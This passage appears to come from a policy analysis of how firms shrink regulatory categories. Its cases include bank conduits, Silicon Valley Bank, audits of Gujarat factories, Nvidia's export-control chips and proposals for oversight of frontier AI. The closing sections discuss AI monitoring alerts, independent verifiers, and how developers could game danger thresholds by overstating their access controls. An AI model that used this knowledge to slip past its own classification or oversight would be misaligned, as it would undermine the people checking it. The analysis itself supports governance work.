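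In Europe, by contrast, international accounting standards made banks include conduits in their accounts, but most of their regulators ignored this when calculating required capital, and the Basel rules did not yet contain a leverage ratio. A fix therefore needed both accounts that included conduits and a capital rule that used those accounts.

American accounting standard-setters closed the loophole in 2009. A bank must now put a conduit's assets on its own balance sheet if it controls the conduit's important decisions and has a significant stake in its gains or losses. Selling a thin slice of the risk no longer removes the assets. Bank regulators ended the 2004 exclusion in early 2010. Basel III, the international agreement that followed the crisis, added a leverage ratio that also counts some promises off the balance sheet.

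Basel III also dealt directly with short-term funding. Its liquidity coverage ratio requires a bank to hold enough easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. A bank that supports a conduit must assume that investors will refuse to renew any paper that matures in those 30 days. If all the paper funding a $1 billion conduit matures in that period, the bank needs $1 billion of easily sold assets, so calling the promise "liquidity support" no longer makes it cheap. A companion rule, the net stable funding ratio, limits a bank's reliance on short-term money over a year.

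The leverage ratio is a useful backstop because a bank cannot improve it by labeling assets as safer. Acharya and colleagues found that total assets at their sample of banks grew from 1.8 to 2.2 times risk-weighted assets between 2000 and 2006, a sign that banks were finding ways to make assets count for less. They also cite research in which the leverage ratio predicted banks' share prices during the crisis better than the risk-weighted ratios did. This may be partly because few banks were managing their business to meet it. When the leverage ratio is the stricter of the two rules, a bank has a reason to swap government bonds for riskier loans that need no more capital. The leverage ratio therefore works best alongside risk-weighted rules, because each limits abuse of the other.

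Some lending has since moved to private credit funds, which lend to companies with money from pension funds, insurers and other investors. Bank rules are one reason among several, since these funds can also lend faster and on more flexible terms. Banks also lend to the funds. Suppose a bank would need $8 million of capital to lend $100 million to a company. If it instead lends $60 million to a fund that adds $40 million from its investors and makes the same loan, the bank needs just under $1 million of capital, provided its share qualifies for a 20% risk weight.

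The bank's risk has fallen because the fund's investors lose their $40 million before the bank loses anything. To that extent, the lower capital requirement matches the lower risk, unlike the relief for conduits. The lower requirement would become perimeter arbitrage if the bank also promised to rescue the fund or its investors, or if many funds failed together and the $40 million proved too little. To tell the difference, supervisors need to know what banks have promised as well as what they have lent.

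### The threshold that Congress raised

In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the crisis, Congress also required the Federal Reserve to set stricter standards for banking groups with at least $50 billion in assets. These standards included stress tests, liquidity rules and plans for an orderly failure. In 2018 Congress raised the general threshold to $250 billion but let the Fed apply such standards to groups with at least $100 billion. In 2019 the Fed sorted large banks into four categories and reduced the requirements for those in the lowest.

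Silicon Valley Bank's parent company had about $212 billion in assets when the bank failed on 10 March 2023. It had tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as technology companies deposited money, most of it above the deposit insurance limit. The bank put much of this money into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 8 March it announced a loss of $1.8 billion and a plan to raise capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the day after.

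The Federal Reserve named four causes in the *Executive Summary* of its own review, published that April. The bank's managers failed to control its risks. Supervisors underestimated its weaknesses, and were then too slow to make it fix the ones they found. Finally, looser rules and a change in supervisory policy had lowered standards and encouraged a "less assertive supervisory approach".

The Federal Reserve also estimated how the bank would have fared under the old rules. It would have missed the full liquidity coverage ratio by about $8 billion in December 2022 and $14 billion in February 2023. It would have had to deduct $1.9 billion of unrealised losses from its capital, lowering its main capital ratio from 12.1% to 10.4%. The Fed would have first stress-tested it in 2020, whereas the new rules did not require a test until 2024. But the bank would still have passed the net stable funding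 ratio and the 3% leverage ratio, so the leverage ratio would not have exposed this danger, although it would have caught the conduits.

Congress's new threshold explains only part of this difference. Under the old rules, the bank would have faced the full liquidity ratio and the deduction for losses because it had more than $10 billion of foreign exposure. Regulators dropped that separate trigger in 2019. The Fed notes that the bank might have limited its foreign exposure or size to avoid these rules if they had stayed in force.

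### Did the change cause the failure?

The Fed did not go that far. It concluded that higher requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made the bank more resilient, as quoted in regreport.info's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023). Others give the change even less weight. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* notes that the liquidity rules were not necessarily designed to catch problems like SVB's, and treated some of the bank's troublesome assets and deposits fairly leniently. *A Mea Culpa from the Fed*, from the American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, blames inflation and the Fed's own interest rate increases instead of the 2018 law.

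The size of the run supports the sceptics, since another $14 billion of liquid assets would not have met withdrawals of $140 billion. But the old rules could have helped six months before the run. The Fed estimates that the bank's full liquidity ratio was already down to 73% in September 2022. Under the old rules, the bank would have had to publish that ratio every quarter, and either find more liquid assets or explain the shortfall. The rule change probably removed a useful warning, though nobody can know whether the managers would have acted on it in time.

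Even under the stricter regime, the bank's managers responded to the warnings they did receive partly by narrowing what counted as dangerous, and supervisors allowed it. In April 2022, when the bank was over its internal limit for interest rate risk, managers changed the model's assumptions about how long depositors would stay instead of reducing the risk. From July, the bank repeatedly failed its own liquidity stress test. Managers arranged some extra funding but also switched to less conservative assumptions, which hid part of the problem. Supervisors accepted a description of the liquidity shortfall as "operational", although the shortfall broke a regulation and should have led to an order for immediate action.

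Michelle Bowman, now the Fed's vice chair for supervision, emphasises this failure to act. In September 2026, she announced the first results of an independent review (Bowman, 2026, *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings*). Supervisors had known about SVB's main vulnerabilities at least nine months before it failed, according to EconoTimes' *Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says* (2026). Campbell (2026), in *Bowman calls for supervisory reform after preliminary SVB report*, writes that Bowman believes the findings support new reporting practices among supervisors. In testimony published on 30 November, Bowman again cited the review's finding that supervisory action had not fixed the bank's problems (EconoTimes, 2026, *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure*).

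Her account is compatible with the 2023 review, which also blamed slow supervisors. But the two causes are hard to separate. The review found that policymakers' directives had made supervisors hesitate to hold a growing bank to large-bank standards early. Moving the threshold may therefore have weakened supervision of banks both above and below it.

The 2018 change has a mixed record on the tests for telling narrowing from correction. A legislature made it in public, and many banks with just over $50 billion in assets were probably never a threat to the financial system. But size was a poor guide to the danger at Silicon Valley Bank, which came from rapid growth and from long-term assets funded by deposits that customers could withdraw in a day. *The fundamental principles of financial regulation* had recommended judging firms by their leverage, growth and mismatch between long-term assets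 and short-term funding. Raising the size limit without adding such measures exempted dangerous banks from the stricter rules along with harmless ones.

*Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (Berry, 2026) reports that the Fed plans to raise its thresholds again, so that banks must be larger before tougher standards apply. An increase that only offset inflation would keep those standards on banks of the same real size. A larger increase would need evidence that the banks it released were safe, and after the bank failures of 2023 that evidence should cover how fast the banks are growing and how quickly their depositors could leave.

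## Measures that have kept categories from shrinking

Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors accepted the bank's mild description of a serious shortfall even though they did not work for it. Private checkers have a stronger reason to be lenient, because the firm they check usually hires and pays them. An experiment on factories in western India measured how much this arrangement distorts the results and how much a different arrangement can correct them.

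### Changing who hires and pays the checker

The Indian state of Gujarat requires factories that could pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid a private auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollutants in its air and water. If a report showed a violation, the state's regulator could fine the plant or close it. An auditor who filed a false report could lose its certification. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while doing one properly cost up to about 40,000, and some auditors evidently did not take all the measurements they reported.

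Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a reform of this system with the regulator's help. They randomly assigned about half of the 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to new rules for 2009 and 2010. They also assigned an auditor to each of these plants at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers returned unannounced to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy, with the most accurate half of the auditors receiving 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

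The table shows the results for airborne particulates, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre.

| Share of readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Independent engineers, same plants | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit, while the engineers found 59% above it. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, much as French firms cluster at 49 employees. The engineers did not find this cluster, as they would have if it had an innocent cause, such as plants cleaning up only as much as the law required.

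Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as legal. The reform cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year and reported higher pollution at the plants where the researchers paid them, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group than in the comparison group. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator reserving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference in averages,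 and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the effect.

The experiment can't show which part of the reform mattered most, because every reformed plant got the whole package. Reported pollution jumped when payment for accuracy began, which suggests that this part had its own effect. The parts also support each other. Repeat checks do little if plants can still choose an auditor known to be lenient, and if nobody repeated the measurements, a plant could get around central payment by bribing the auditor.

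The reform cost about 21,000 rupees ($420) more per audit than the old system and did not change which plants submitted audit reports. In both groups, about 30% of plants filed no report in a typical year, sometimes because they disputed that the requirement applied to them. A plant could therefore still avoid an honest auditor by staying out of the audited category.

AI evaluation would be harder to reform in this way. Engineers can remeasure a chimney's smoke with a standard instrument, but nobody has an equally reliable one for measuring a model's ability to help build a weapon. Random assignment also needs many interchangeable auditors, and METR's review of Anthropic alone took a small team more than two months. Repeat checks would be easier to adopt. A regulator could rerun a random fifth of a developer's tests without notice, and METR has already shown that a second look at a company's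 data is useful by calculating the figure of 1.97.

### Rules that follow substance

Even an honest auditor can only apply the definition as written, so a firm may redesign a transaction or product to fall outside it. Tax authorities have dealt with this for almost a century. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), a woman had moved shares through a company that existed for less than a week so that she would owe capital gains tax instead of the higher tax on a dividend. Although she had followed the wording of the tax code, the US Supreme Court ruled against her because the company had no business purpose.

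Many countries have enacted general anti-avoidance rules, which let an authority or court ignore an arrangement that fits the wording of a tax law but defeats its purpose. Under the closest American equivalent, in the tax code since 2010, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from the tax saving, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than that saving. If either condition is not met, the taxpayer loses the benefit and owes a penalty of 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if the taxpayer did not disclose the relevant facts. Britain's rule of 2013 covers only "abusive" arrangements, and the tax authority must consult an independent panel before using it.

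Under a similar rule, a bank supervisor could have asked whether moving loans into a conduit changed who would bear the losses. Because sponsors still bore about 97% of them, the bank would have needed full capital. For AI, a similar rule could treat an "experimental" model as released once the general public can use it.

The drawback of anti-avoidance rules is that an honest firm may not know whether its arrangement will survive, and it will pay lawyers to find out. The authority also needs the skill and the will to challenge well-advised companies. American bank regulators in 2004 understood the conduits but exempted them anyway. It is hard to measure how well the rules work because a legislature usually applies them to everyone at once, which leaves no comparison group like the one in Gujarat.

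### Chips built beneath American export limits

American export controls show how quickly an industry can design around a precise limit. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence, which it would normally refuse, to sell China any chip that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score multiplies the trillions of operations a chip performs each second by the number of bits in each operation.

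Nvidia's A100 chip met both conditions. Within weeks, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing score but a slower link. In early 2023 it followed with the H800, a similarly modified version of its newer H100, whose score was more than three times the limit. The Chinese developer DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. A designer can avoid a trigger that requires two conditions by making a chip that fails just one, and Nvidia reduced link speed because it mattered less to its customers than processing power.

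The department replaced the limits in October 2023. It dropped the condition about links, so a score of 4,800 was enough on its own. The new limits also covered any data-centre chip with a score of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92, where density is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The density test was meant to stop buyers from combining many small, efficient chips in place of a large one. Exporters of a band of weaker chips had to notify the government, which could then demand a licence. The band began at a score of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a score of 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

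| Nvidia chip | Processing score | Link speed (GB/s) | Density | Covered in 2022 | Covered in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

After the change, Nvidia designed the H20, which fell just below both limits for the lower band. The new rule still removed much of the danger that concerned the government, because the H20's score was 85% lower than the H800's and the chip was much worse for training large models. Some of the danger remained because the 2023 limits did not cover memory speed, and the H20's memory was faster than the H100's, which made it useful for running finished models.

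In April 2025 the Commerce Department told Nvidia that it also needed a licence for the H20, using a power to notify a single company. The power is somewhat like an anti-avoidance rule, since officials can use it against a product that meets every published limit. They can also use it without publishing a general standard. A few months later, they agreed to license the H20.

In January 2026 the department began to consider licences case by case for chips with scores below 21,000 and memory speeds below 6,500 gigabytes a second, a range that includes Nvidia's H200. These chips remained in the sensitive category, but the department no longer presumed it would refuse a licence. It also required an independent American laboratory to confirm each product's specifications, which makes it hard for an exporter to misreport a chip's score. An exporter can still design its next chip to stay within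 the limits.

### Making the costly label cheaper

A firm has less reason to avoid a label that costs little. Screening every item quickly and fully reviewing only those that fail can reduce the cost. Suppose 1,000 items include 20 dangerous ones. At the earlier figure of 10 per review, fully reviewing them all would cost 10,000. If a quick test costs 1 per item, catches 95% of the dangerous items and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones, 117 items would go to full review. The total cost would be 2,170, plus a social loss of 1,000 from the one dangerous item the test misses.

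Screening fails when the firm sets too lenient a pass mark or trains its product to pass, or when a cheap check replaces the full one. Gujarat's old audits were cheap because auditors skipped some of the work, and the regulator's staff trusted them so little that they barely read the reports. A low price is therefore a sign that a test may be inadequate, unless someone occasionally repeats it properly.

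Another measure is to build safeguards before anyone knows whether an AI model needs them. In the earlier model, if a firm has already spent 25 of the 30 that safeguards cost, its cutoff falls from 50% to about 22%. This fits the behaviour of Anthropic and OpenAI, which accepted precautionary labels for Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.3-Codex after months of work on the required protections.

Building safeguards early costs money that may be wasted, and a company short of cash or time will put it off. It also helps only with the dangers the company prepared for. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI prepared much more for misuse than for misalignment.

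### Who has to prove what

When there is little evidence about whether an item is dangerous, its classification depends on the default. An item can stay outside the sensitive category until someone shows that it is dangerous, which was NIH's default for the coronavirus work in Wuhan, or inside until someone shows that it is safe, which was Anthropic's default for Claude Opus 4. The second default gives a firm a reason to pay for good tests, because it can no longer get a product out of the category by testing less.

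Drug regulation shows the drawback of requiring proof before a product can be sold. Since 1962, American law has required drug companies to show that a new drug works before they sell it. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman calculated that an average of 43 new drugs a year reached the market in the decade before the change and 16 a year in the decade after. He concluded that patients had lost more than they gained. Critics replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and that some of the missing drugs would not have worked. The comparison still shows that requiring proof can hold back many products, both good and bad.

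A fair version of the rule needs to state in advance what evidence would be enough to lift a restriction and how soon someone must answer. Without these terms, harmless work can stay blocked for as long as the tuberculosis projects that NIH paused in 2025. The rule also needs an outside judge, which Anthropic's "affirmative case" lacked.

In September 2026, American senators were discussing a weaker form of this rule for AI, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). It would let the commerce secretary request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Developers would have to make their case only when an official asked.

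### Settling the definition before the result

Someone who already knows the result can choose a definition to suit it. Medical researchers could once run a trial, look at several outcomes and present the most favourable one as the main result. From 2000, researchers running large American trials increasingly had to register their main outcome publicly beforehand. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, compared 55 large heart disease trials funded by the US government. They found that 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000 showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later.

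Registration may not explain the whole drop, because treatments also improved and became harder to beat. But the difference is large, and registration takes little effort. An AI developer could do the same by publishing its tests and pass marks before it trains a model. Tests do go out of date, as Anthropic found with its autonomy tasks. When that happens, a developer can report results from both the registered test and the new one, and use the registered result to decide about the current model.

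Marked-up copies of each revision, like those Anthropic publishes, take almost no effort to produce but show only changes to the text. Employees are most likely to notice changes that don't appear in the text, such as cuts in the effort put into tests.

Boeing's engineers noticed the danger of relying on a single sensor but did not tell the FAA. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010) examines 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. In 82% of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, the employee reported being fired, leaving under pressure or losing responsibilities. Legal protection helps, but the study suggests that money may matter more. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where a whistleblower can often claim a share of what the government recovers, compared with 14% in other industries. Rewards can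 also encourage weak complaints, and they work best where a court can calculate the loss, but a model whose danger was rated too low may never cause a measurable loss.

### When reviewers receive too much

Several of these measures enlarge the sensitive category, and a category that is too large can also hide danger. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2007) analyses this problem using the rules against money laundering. Banks must report suspicious transactions to the government and can be fined if they fail to report one that turns out to be criminal, but they lose little by reporting an innocent customer. As fines rise, banks therefore report transactions that seem less suspicious. Reports on every transaction would give investigators no more guidance than no reports at all.

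Suppose investigators have time to examine 1,000 reports a year. If banks send only their 1,000 most suspicious cases and 20% of these are criminal, investigators catch 200 criminals. If banks add 9,000 weaker cases, of which 1% are criminal, the reports include 290 criminals. But if investigators can't tell the strong cases from the weak ones and pick 1,000 at random, they catch about 29.

American figures fit this account. Banks' reports rose from roughly 200,000 in 2001 to more than 500,000 in 2005, after Congress tightened the rules and regulators imposed large fines. Takáts found that money-laundering prosecutions fell as reports multiplied. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed 19 of them in 2018 and found that law enforcement had followed up on a median of about 4% of their reports. Neither finding is conclusive, because prosecutors had new priorities after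 the attacks of September 2001 and investigators also search old reports without telling the bank.

Fines had led banks to report cases that weren't suspicious enough to be worth reporting from society's point of view, and the 2026 penalties could have the same effect on pathogen researchers. Takáts proposed lowering the fines and charging banks a fee for each report, so that they would filter their cases before sending them.

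For AI, the risk of swamping reviewers depends on what people have to report. A few companies release perhaps several dozen frontier models a year, and a competent agency could examine all of them. But a company may generate thousands of monitoring alerts, and OpenAI's staff were already much slower than its monitors in the September 2026 incident. A wide category is therefore safer when someone who can rank the cases looks at them quickly before any full review.

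### What current AI proposals contain

Existing American state laws leave the definition of danger largely to developers. California trusts companies to design their own risk management and gives the government power to verify their claims, and Singer and colleagues report that this approach has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Illinois goes further on verification. It is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). An auditor will find few violations if a company's framework is vague. If the company also chooses and pays the auditor, it has the same influence over the result as a factory had under Gujarat's old system.

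A bill in the US House of Representatives would address part of this problem by requiring each very large developer to retain an "independent verification organization" licensed by the government (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Frontier Act Section by Section*, 2026). The verifier would continuously assess whether the developer's framework, governance and protections reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, so a developer could not pass merely by following a weak framework. Civil penalties would reach $1 million per violation per day, or $90 million for a violation lasting 90 days, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation. But a developer that retains its own verifier could still look for a lenient one, unless the government withdraws licences from verifiers whose results prove unreliable.

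*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned American proposal, would have the government take over classification. Federal standards, energy, defence, intelligence and health agencies would jointly publish hazard levels for AI within six months, with the safeguards required at each level. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and would follow the example of nuclear hazard categories and laboratory biosafety levels. Federal examiners would work inside the leading developers, with full access to models and facilities, and review safeguards while models are still in training.

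Of these plans, this one departs furthest from letting developers define and check how dangerous their own models are, but developers would still design the safeguards and know far more about their models than the examiners. The proposal is partly based on bank supervision, and Silicon Valley Bank failed even though its supervisors knew its main weaknesses. Examiners therefore need the authority to stop work, and deadlines for using it. Testing the hazard levels against real incidents is sensible, but it works better for cyberattacks, which happen often, than for pandemics, which can't be used for practice.

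Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) also calls for compulsory government testing before release, but only for models at the "true frontier". Other models would undergo developers' own tests and outside assessment that increases with risk. The paper calls on governments to set graduated limits on AI that does research autonomously, and to establish in advance the legal authority to restrict dangerous activities, including by limiting access to computing power. Microsoft would leave final decisions on requirements to governments, but asks them to build on existing industry standards.

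The effect of a rule that covers only frontier models would depend heavily on who decides which models qualify, and the rule could allow exemptions like GPT-4.1's every year. Senator Maria Cantwell's plan puts more emphasis on how often tests happen. Stiffler (2026), in *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*, reports that it calls for mandatory safety standards and continuous independent testing. Continuous testing would make it harder for a developer to choose a convenient time for a test.

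On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, also argued for shared standards. Downes (2026), in a commentary of the same title, quotes its two principles. One calls for "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. The other is that going past each capability threshold "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place", which puts the burden of proof on the developer.

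According to Downes, OpenAI refers to perplexity as a standard for measuring progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A value of 10 means that, on average, predicting the next token is as uncertain as choosing among ten equally likely ones. Perplexity is easy to calculate and doesn't depend on what a company calls its model. But it varies with the text and with how the model divides it into tokens, and two models with the same perplexity can differ greatly in hacking ability after later training. Downes considers the whole statement "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits." This criticism is too harsh on the second principle, which would constrain the developer if someone else judged the demonstration. It is fairer to the first, because an evolving limit can move whenever a model approaches it.

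Shared thresholds need shared measurements, and research on these is at an early stage. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose a common minimum that any company could exceed with stricter rules of its own. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, they would base it on expected harm:

expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempted attacks a year, P the chance that one succeeds, and h the harm from each success. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs $1 million, for a total of $20 million. If a model raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, the total becomes $45 million, so the model adds $25 million. The researchers then multiply by a factor for how widely the developer offers the model. If giving access only to vetted customers cuts the added harm to a fifth, $5 million remains.

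They think a common cyber threshold is feasible because Google DeepMind's threshold and OpenAI's High level describe roughly the same harm, although Anthropic has no cyber threshold. For AI research, they propose a threshold based on the rate of progress, which they say already covers the wording all three companies use. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to justify any number. Without one, capable models would stay in the sensitive category under a rule that covers models until someone shows they are safe, but would fall outside it under a rule that covers them only once someone shows they are dangerous.

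Anterola and colleagues stress that their cyber figures are illustrative and that the evidence is weakest for their estimate of how much restricted access reduces harm. Developers have the most influence over that estimate, because they design the access controls and hold the records of how often people bypass them. A developer whose model exceeded the common threshold could bring it back under by claiming that its controls cut the harm to a tenth instead of a fifth, so an outside auditor would need to test the controls as well as the model.
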